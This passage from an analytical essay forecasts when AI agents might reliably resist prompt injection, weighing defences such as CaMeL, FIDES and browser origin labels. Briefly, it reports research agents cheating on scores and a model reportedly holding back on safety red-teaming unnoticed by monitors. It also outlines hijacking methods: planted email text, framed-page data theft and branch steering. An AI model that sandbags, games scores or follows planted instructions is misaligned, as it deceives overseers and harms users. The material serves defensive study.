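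He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an unprivileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that an attacker who hijacks an agent can do anything its tools allow.

The best reply is to accept all of this and put the boundary outside the model. Ordinary software around a model can decide which actions are possible, whatever the model has read, just as AT&T solved its problem without teaching exchanges to recognise fake tones. David C recommends this himself and cites some of the designs below. They are meant to make a confused model harmless, so they don't depend on fixing the model, which he doubts anyone can do.

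A harder objection to the comparison with SQL injection is that a developer writes a parameterised query before any customer types a name, whereas people want agents partly because agents can decide what to do after reading something. The comparison therefore works well only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

### One email task in CaMeL

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a fixed program and labels on the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

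1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter gives the address the same label, because it came from the email.
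4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the recipient. If the user's rules already list the address as trusted, the message goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

Planted text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The DeepMind team pointed out that under Willison's original design, the agent would then have sent the message there. CaMeL instead stops at the fourth step.

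The attacker also can't add a step to the program. In OpenAI's example, the user wanted a draft of an out-of-office reply, so the program would have no line that emails the chief executive. The resignation letter couldn't be sent even if the attacker had found wording that every model follows. CaMeL therefore passes the test for an architectural change.

CaMeL does not protect the content of what the quarantined model writes. If a user asks for a summary of urgent email, planted text could still make that model leave out a contract deadline. CaMeL also needs somebody to write and maintain its rules. Its developers warn that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

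*Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes CaMeL as an important advance. This is consistent with Schneier's later view that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, because CaMeL protects only the tasks it can plan.

### When the next step is in the email

Suppose the user asks the agent to do whatever Bob's latest email requests. Bob may want a document, a meeting or a payment, but the privileged model can't read the email and so can't write the program.

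The developer could have the privileged model prepare a branch for each likely request and let the quarantined model choose between them. The agent then can't do anything outside those branches, and a forged email can still trigger any of them. The agent could instead ask the user what Bob wants, but that saves the user little work. Or the privileged model could read the email, but that would make hijacking possible again.

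*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sorts AgentDojo's user tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. They do in about a fifth of tasks overall, with 5% for the office workspace, 10% for travel, 43% for Slack and 44% for banking. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. AgentDojo's tasks are short, so the share could well be higher in real work.

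### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft also built FIDES, which lets the agent choose its steps one at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

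The software then enforces two rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it.

An agent that read a stranger's email would soon be allowed to do little else. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text behind a variable name, so the planning model can pass an email on without reading it. The planning model can also send a question to a quarantined model that can answer only yes or no. If the user wants any meeting request in the last three emails added to the calendar, the planning model needs only a yes or no on whether there is one. The quarantined model then extracts the date and guests into another hidden variable. An attacker could still cause a false calendar entry, but a yes or no cannot carry instructions to do something else.

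In tests with GPT-4o, AgentDojo's strongest static attack hijacked an ordinary agent in 152 cases. It succeeded in 21 cases against FIDES with its rules switched off and in none with them on. Because the rules don't depend on the wording of an attack, this result should hold up better than a zero from a trained model or a scanner. But the rules need correct labels. The researchers labelled as untrusted the data fields that the test's attacks used, while a company would have to label its own data without knowing where an attack would come from. The researchers also didn't count attacks that only falsified text.

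Information can still leak through the agent's choices. The formal analysis *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that takes one of two branches depending on a quarantined model's answer. Planted text makes the answer depend on a private note, so an attacker who can see which branch the agent took learns something about the note. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak. Preventing it would essentially bar an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data.

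### Simpler rules

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs for agents that do a limited range of tasks. All six require that text an agent has read cannot trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
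| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads anything | Change the content, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools refers to untrusted text only by name | Falsify values, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, unless labels restrict their use |
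| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the choice of action, but not the answer |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss ten applications but don't report measured success rates. They expect a fixed plan to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because a stranger's text should rarely decide what the assistant does. The 5% share for AgentDojo's office tasks supports this. Planted text could still make the model use invisible characters to hide private information in its reply.

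Meta's Rule of Two, from late 2025, is simpler still. As Poireault reports it, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. For example, an agent that reads strangers' web pages and sends messages can't leak private data if it has no access to any.

The rule has no attack success rate, because its effect depends on which property a developer gives up. It also doesn't guarantee safety. The same agent could still send harmful messages, and Ariel Fogel of OWASP says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. An email assistant normally has all three, so under the rule it would need constant approval.

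### Separate channels inside the model

Developers would avoid most of these restrictions if the model itself could keep instructions and data apart. *AgentSys* (2026) describes how StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign train a model on inputs with one slot for the user's instruction and another for data, so that it learns to follow only instructions in the first slot. Other researchers have changed the model's input layer to mark every token with its source.

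Separate slots are easy to use because they need no rules or approvals, and the agent can still read an email and decide what to do next. But the text in both slots goes through the same network, and only training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues almost always beat both StruQ and Meta SecAlign. If an attacker finds wording that the model follows, nothing else prevents the harm, so these methods are incremental even though they use separate slots.

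A model with a hard internal boundary would be a true equivalent of the parameterised query. The boundary would also have to let data inform the model's answer without influencing its choice of action, and nobody has demonstrated this in a leading model.

### How much useful work is lost

| Design | Test | Tasks completed without the design | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
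| FIDES with GPT-4o | AgentDojo, average of four settings | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL adapted to a desktop | 86 OSWorld tasks | – | 26% |
| COBRA | The same 86 tasks | – | 42% |

CaMeL's 77%, reported by its developers, is close to the 80% required in the laboratory question. FIDES is much further away, but it completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with a less capable model. The CaMeL and FIDES results are from 2025, and current models would probably make better plans. For agents that work through well-defined tools, 80% looks achievable.

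Agents that operate a desktop through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the whole plan before seeing the screen, so the plan had to allow for cookie notices, missing buttons and windows that were already open. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in AgentDojo. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

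An attacker can also steer such an agent into the wrong branch of its plan. For example, if the plan says to close any cookie notice, an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click on it. Labels help little here because the same click command can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduced COBRA in October to deal with this. COBRA completed 36 of the 86 tasks, against 22 for the design by Foerster and colleagues. That is good progress in nine months, but COBRA still fails more than half the tasks, so it is not a finished product.

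*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that complex tasks need plans and security rules that change as the agent works. This would recover some of the lost usefulness. But if untrusted text can influence the changes, an attacker may be able to use that text to influence them.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. The paper also found that many defences had scored well on older tests by suppressing what the agent read, because those tests seldom required the agent to use it.

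### Who would pay for it

The company that sells an agent pays for the extra computing and loses customers if a rival's agent can do more. Its customers write the rules and approve the doubtful actions. Much of the harm from a hijacking falls on users and on the people whose data they hold, so the seller has only a weak incentive to change the architecture, as browser makers had only a weak incentive to replace memory-unsafe code. A bank that uses agents for its own payments has a stronger incentive because it would bear the losses itself.

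Old software is less of an obstacle than it was for memory safety. CaMeL and FIDES don't need email services or websites to change, because software around the agent's tools can attach the labels. Costa and colleagues suggest using DMARC, an email standard, to decide whether a sender's address is genuine, although most domains with a DMARC record don't enforce it. Companies would still have to label their internal data and write rules for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features that make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

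No leading general-purpose agent is known to run all its work through such a design by default. Anthropic's main safeguards, its input scanners and action blockers, are incremental. Google announced in December 2025 that Chrome's agent would have a separate model to check planned actions without being shown the web page, and limits on which sites the agent could use for a task. The site limits are a structural barrier, but the checking model can still misjudge an action.

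A developer that adopted a full design could turn it on for every customer at once, as webmail providers did with spam filters. The delay is therefore more likely to come from deciding to accept a less capable agent than from distributing one.

### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

Browsers have had a strong boundary between websites since 1995. The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading a page from another, so a malicious page can't read a bank statement open in the next tab. But an agent that can read both pages and type into either can carry information from one to the other.

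In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers that include AI agents in January and February 2026. In their main test, a malicious page displayed another site inside a frame. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent read planted instructions to include the framed site's content and enter the summary in a form that sent it to the attacker.

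The attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents enough access for such an attack, but the researchers did not demonstrate a complete theft on those three. The attack works only if the framed site lets other sites display it, and many sensitive sites don't. The browsers may have changed since February, so the results are best taken as evidence of how companies designed their first agents.

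In the affected browsers, the same-origin policy now protects users only to the extent that the agent resists hijacking. The problem had an architectural solution, but the companies made it depend on incremental defences again. According to the University of Washington, Kohlbrenner concluded that "browser agents aren't ready for the public", and Roesner said that competitive pressure was pushing companies to release them. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer but could do less.

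A boundary for agents is technically possible. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, added one to BrowserOS, an open-source browser. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. If the agent tries to write any of it on a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. SOPGuard prevented every violation in the researchers' own test. It made the browser only 2% to 6% slower and did not significantly reduce the number of tasks completed.

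The remaining burden falls on the user. Users have to approve the transfer when they ask an agent to copy flight details from an email to a calendar on another site, and also when the agent is about to send those details to an attacker. SOPGuard can't distinguish the two cases, so its protection depends on how carefully users read the warning.

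## Combine the evidence into a dated forecast

The starting estimate, a 16% chance of a workable defence within five years, is measured in calendar years and comes from problems that people mostly worked on without AI. If AI lets researchers do several years' work in one, the same history implies a higher chance per year, unless AI helps attackers just as much.

### How much faster is research?

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing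 AI progress in mathematics*.

At the rate Bergal found for conjectures, 0.6% a year, mathematicians would settle about 24 of 4,000 problems a year, so 372 results would take them about 15 years. This comparison favors the model, because OpenAI's total includes partial progress and Bergal's conjectures were famous enough for Wikipedia. But even a third as many results would equal about five years' work, which would still be a huge change.

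Security research probably won't speed up as much, because a proof is much easier to check than a defence. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and two that depended on it. OpenAI found the error within a day, and a computer can check many of the other proofs line by line. A defence against hijacking has to withstand attackers, and nobody can check in advance everything they might try.

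Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery and prompt injection, in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the score before trying again. For each failure, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

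The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person. However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

For hijacking, the larger gap is in the tests. The agents trained a model with only about 2 billion parameters to resist prompt injection, and the benchmarks were static. A separate audit with simulated hostile conversations found improvements in almost every case, but such conversations are much easier to withstand than an attacker who studies the defence. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when agents work for days.

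AI agents doing research can also mislead the people relying on them. The study detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a leading model did worse work on safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that, even without bad intent, automated research can look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed that defences against hijacking already had this problem when humans did all the research.

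AI helps more directly with ordinary software. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and developers can use the same ability to find and fix them first. If AI could also translate old C into Rust reliably, companies could replace code they had expected to keep for decades. That would speed up replacement of the installed base, which is the slowest part of improving memory safety. It would help much less with hijacking, because engineers are still looking for a defence.

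### What automated attackers gain

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing failures, such as hijackings, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest training runs of that kind.

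OpenAI then recreated the scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and ran GPT-Red against its older model GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office after practising on a simulation. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

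The same tool has helped defenders. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of the tool to train the models before it. An early version discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

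OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, which for now gives the defender an advantage. But GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at hiding instructions in images (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so human attackers still have openings it would miss. Other organisations can also train similar attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that two public models, tested with safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network in which the testers had planted no way in. More than 100 companies predicted in an open letter that AI would help defenders fix old weaknesses and that attacks would become more frequent and more complicated (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

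Any fixed threshold becomes harder to meet as attackers improve. The laboratory question allows 500 attempts on each scenario in every year, but 500 attempts by an attacker in 2031 will be much harder to survive than 500 today.

### Slow adoption and reopened problems

Faster research doesn't by itself get a remedy deployed, as the move to new encryption standards shows. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. More than two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI still expected to need several more years to move their systems to them. Both companies had a remedy and no shortage of researchers or AI, but they also had other priorities.

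Anthropic and OpenAI changed their plans after their unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which made the move more urgent. Anthropic (2026) announced the findings in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. The new standards do not share the weaknesses, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to finish moving to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large companies also signed, urges everyone else to hurry too. A serious enough warning can therefore shorten an adoption delay, but this one came only after years had passed.

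The announcement also shows a weakness in the base rates, which treat every solution as permanent. Secure communication was the only success on the strict reading of the 1995 list of hard problems. According to the companies, the newly found weaknesses "have always existed". Part of this problem is open again for systems that have not moved to the new standards.

A forecaster should therefore decide whether the question is about passing a test once or staying secure. The laboratory question is about passing once, so a later break doesn't change the answer. A company deciding what an agent may do in 2031 also needs to know whether the defence will still hold then. If an agent passes at the end of 2028 and each year brings a 5% chance of an attack that defeats its defence, the chance that the defence still holds at the end of 2031 is 0.95³, or 86%.

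### Turning faster research into a yearly rate

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then speeds up by:

> 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Inventing and testing defences might be 60% of the work, with the rest spent on trials with customers, outside testing and decisions about how much usefulness to give up. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 2.2 times as fast, since 1/(0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2. Even if the first part took no time, the whole job would go only 2.5 times as fast.

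Now suppose that AI attackers break 30% of the defences that would have survived human attackers. The net gain is 2.2 × 0.7, or about 1.5. A calendar year would then produce as many lasting defences as 1.5 years did in the past, and the historical rate of 3.4% a year for problems of hijacking's age would rise to 5.1%. Over five years, this gives:

> 1 − (1 − 0.051)^5 ≈ 23%

The factor of 1.5 and the forecast's other inputs are illustrative guesses. Readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

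### Can training and filters pass alone?

The forecast uses the laboratory question's standard of at most one scenario lost in 40, with 500 adaptive attempts on each. The only difference is the deadlines, which are the end of 2028 and the end of 2031, about two and five years away.

The 23% covers every kind of solution. Engineers solved six problems that were already older than hijacking is now, but only one of them, spam, through incremental work. From one in six, Laplace's rule estimates the incremental share of solutions as (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or a quarter. The starting chance that incremental work solves hijacking by the end of 2031 is therefore about 6%, a quarter of 23%.

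The next step is to update this estimate with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the test results if the forecast comes true divided by the chance of seeing them if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if incremental work passes by 2031 | Chance if it does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of desktop scenarios broken fell from 11 of 14 to 2 of 14 in seven months | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
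| A stronger attacker still broke 36 of 40 coding scenarios, despite input scanners | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |

The two ratios multiply to about 3 (4.5 × 0.67). A 6% chance is odds of 6 to 94, and multiplying by 3 gives 18 to 94. The updated chance is 18/112, or 16%. At a constant yearly rate, a 16% chance over five years means a 7% chance over two.

The 20% in the first row is the most debatable figure. Attack success rates often fall on tests that developers use repeatedly, even when a new attacker later undoes the improvement, so a sceptic could put the figure much higher. Part of the fall may come from the faster research that the factor of 1.5 already accounts for, which is a reason not to choose a ratio far above 4.5.

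### Adding the chance of a redesign

If incremental work fails, an agent with a new architecture might still pass. Judging by history, the chance of an architectural solution by 2031 is 17%, which is the other three quarters of the 23%. But designs such as CaMeL already exist, so a forecaster can estimate the remaining steps directly. Each percentage assumes that the steps above it have happened.

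| Step | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| A public agent has such a design and completes 80% of ordinary tasks | 35% | 60% |
| A qualifying test includes it | 70% | 80% |
| Attackers break no more than one scenario in 40 | 40% | 50% |
| All three | 10% | 24% |

The last step is far from certain because these designs restrict actions better than they protect content. A qualifying test may well include misleading summaries, as the Arena did. Operating a desktop would be even harder.

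The 24% replaces the 17%. Adding the two would count the same possible redesign twice.

A redesign adds to the forecast probability only in cases where incremental work has not passed. By 2031, there is an 84% chance that incremental work has not passed and a 24% chance that a redesign has, so the redesign adds 84% × 24%, or about 20 percentage points. By 2028, it adds 93% × 10%, or about 9 points. These figures assume that the two routes are independent. They may not be, since a developer whose training and filters keep failing has more reason to try a redesign.

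### Reserving room for "never"

The forecast uses the earlier estimate of an 18% chance that no agent will ever reach level 1, unchanged because it already took the current tests and designs into account. The remaining probability is for a pass after the deadline.

| Outcome | At end of 2028 | At end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has passed through incremental work | 7% | 16% |
| Only a redesigned agent has passed | 9% | 20% |
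| No agent has passed, but one will later | 66% | 46% |
| No agent will ever pass | 18% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

The forecast is therefore a 16% chance that some agent passes by the end of 2028 and a 36% chance by the end of 2031. The 2031 figure is more than twice the 16% from history alone. It would still be 32% without the adjustment for faster research, so most of the increase comes from the test results and the existing designs.

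### A sceptic and an optimist

The sceptic thinks that stronger attackers cancel all the gains from faster research, and that falling success rates are just as likely whether or not incremental work eventually passes. The optimist thinks research will be three times as productive even after allowing for stronger attackers. The optimist also gives little weight to the stronger attacker's successes, since those against Fable 5.1 came through an older model.

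| Input | Sceptic | Central | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research factor | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Redesign by 2028, three steps | 15% × 60% × 20% = 2% | 35% × 70% × 40% = 10% | 60% × 80% × 60% = 29% |
| Redesign by 2031, three steps | 35% × 70% × 25% = 6% | 60% × 80% × 50% = 24% | 85% × 90% × 70% = 54% |
| Never | 36% | 18% | 5% |

The same arithmetic gives these forecasts for the end of 2031:

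| Outcome | Sceptic | Central | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed through incremental work | 4% | 16% | 40% |
| Passed only through a redesign | 6% | 20% | 32% |
| Will pass later | 54% | 46% | 23% |
| Never | 36% | 18% | 5% |

For the end of 2028, the chance of a pass is 4% for the sceptic and 42% for the optimist.

To find out which disagreement matters most, a forecaster can start from the central forecast and change one input at a time. This is what happens to the 36% chance of a pass by 2031:

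| Input changed | With the sceptic's value | With the optimist's value |
|---|---|---|
| Research factor | 32% | 43% |
| Likelihood ratio | 29% | 45% |
| Redesign | 21% | 61% |
| Never | 36% | 36% |

The redesign affects the forecast most by far. Nearly all of its effect comes from two steps: whether a redesigned agent can do 80% of the work, and whether it can then hold 39 of 40 scenarios. Changing the chance of "never" has no effect before 2031, because it only moves probability between the last two outcomes.

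The table probably understates the importance of faster research because the calculation treats the two inputs as separate. AI that writes better plans and security rules would also make a redesigned agent more useful, so someone who is optimistic about one input should usually be somewhat optimistic about the other.

### What should change the forecast

Each row below gives a rough likelihood ratio for a possible observation and shows how the observation would change the 36% forecast. A chance of 36% is odds of 0.56 to 1, so a ratio of 2 raises the odds to 1.13 to 1, or 53%.

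| Observation | Ratio | New chance of a pass by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsiders with 500 attempts per scenario break only 3 of 40 | 3 | 63% |
| A leading developer runs its general-purpose agent through a design like CaMeL by default | 2 | 53% |
| A hijacking causes large, well-publicised losses | 1.2 | 40% |
| A new model halves its predecessor's rate on an unchanged test | 1.1 | 38% |
| No agent passes by the end of 2027 | 0.78 | 30% |
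| At the end of 2028, automated attackers still break most scenarios on every public agent | 0.6 | 25% |
| Planted instructions get past the boundary in a leading design and trigger a forbidden action | 0.5 | 22% |

A large loss raises the estimate slightly. It adds little to the existing evidence that agents are vulnerable, but it could persuade companies to accept a less capable agent in exchange for a safer one. The cryptography findings had a similar effect on plans that had been years from completion.

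Another halving on a familiar test should barely change the forecast, because most forecasters expect one whether or not an agent eventually passes. Going without a pass should lower the forecast more than it might seem. The central forecast gives a 36% chance of a pass by the deadline, including about 8% by the end of 2027. If no agent has passed by then, the chance of a pass by the deadline falls to 30% (28 divided by 92). A forecaster who keeps saying 36% as the deadline approaches is in effect becoming more optimistic every year without any new reason.

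These observations overlap, so multiplying all the ratios together would exaggerate the change. For example, a developer that adopts a new design will probably also report better test results, so those results add less evidence than they would alone.

### Misreading the evidence

Different sources often report the same results. OpenAI's post about GPT-Red, its safety report on GPT-5.6 and the news coverage of both describe largely the same tests, so together they should get a single likelihood ratio. The drop in GPT-Red's success rate is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

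A forecaster can also end up answering a different question without anyone noticing. OpenAI's lowest figure, a failure rate of 0.05%, is for direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user. For hijacking, TechRepublic gives a rate of 3.77% for the same model, about 75 times as high. A forecaster who updates a base rate for hijacking on the 0.05% figure makes this mistake. So does one who accepts a pass with 20 attempts per scenario because nobody has run a test with 500.

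High scores can be misleading even when the test is about hijacking. OpenAI describes several of its tests of indirect attacks as saturated, meaning that its newest model at the time scored over 97% and the tests can hardly measure further progress. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar score for a later model, which leaves a failure rate of 2.87%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 44% chance of at least one success within 20 attempts and would be almost certain of one within 500. Saturation is a reason to build a harder test, and the forecast should change only slightly until somebody has run it.

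### Scoring the result

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is:

> (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. These are the possible scores for the 2031 question:

| Forecaster | Chance of a pass | Score if an agent passes | Score if none does |
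|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Central | 36% | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Optimist | 72% | 0.08 | 0.52 |

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 36% but says 10% to sound tough-minded. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected score is 0.36 × 0.81 + 0.64 × 0.01, or 0.30, whereas saying 36% gives 0.23. In general, if a forecaster believes p and says f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p.

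Nobody will know in 2031 whether an agent will never pass, so the last two outcomes have to be scored together as "no agent has passed". One result also can't show who forecasts well, because either the optimist or the sceptic will look best even if 36% was the right estimate.

A fairer comparison needs perhaps 20 or more questions that resolve sooner. Forecasters could predict how many scenarios attackers will break in Gray Swan's next update, or whether a leading developer will adopt a design like CaMeL within a year. They should record each forecast with its date, the question's exact wording and the inputs behind it. If a forecast turns out badly, they can use the inputs to see whether they misjudged research, attackers or the redesign.
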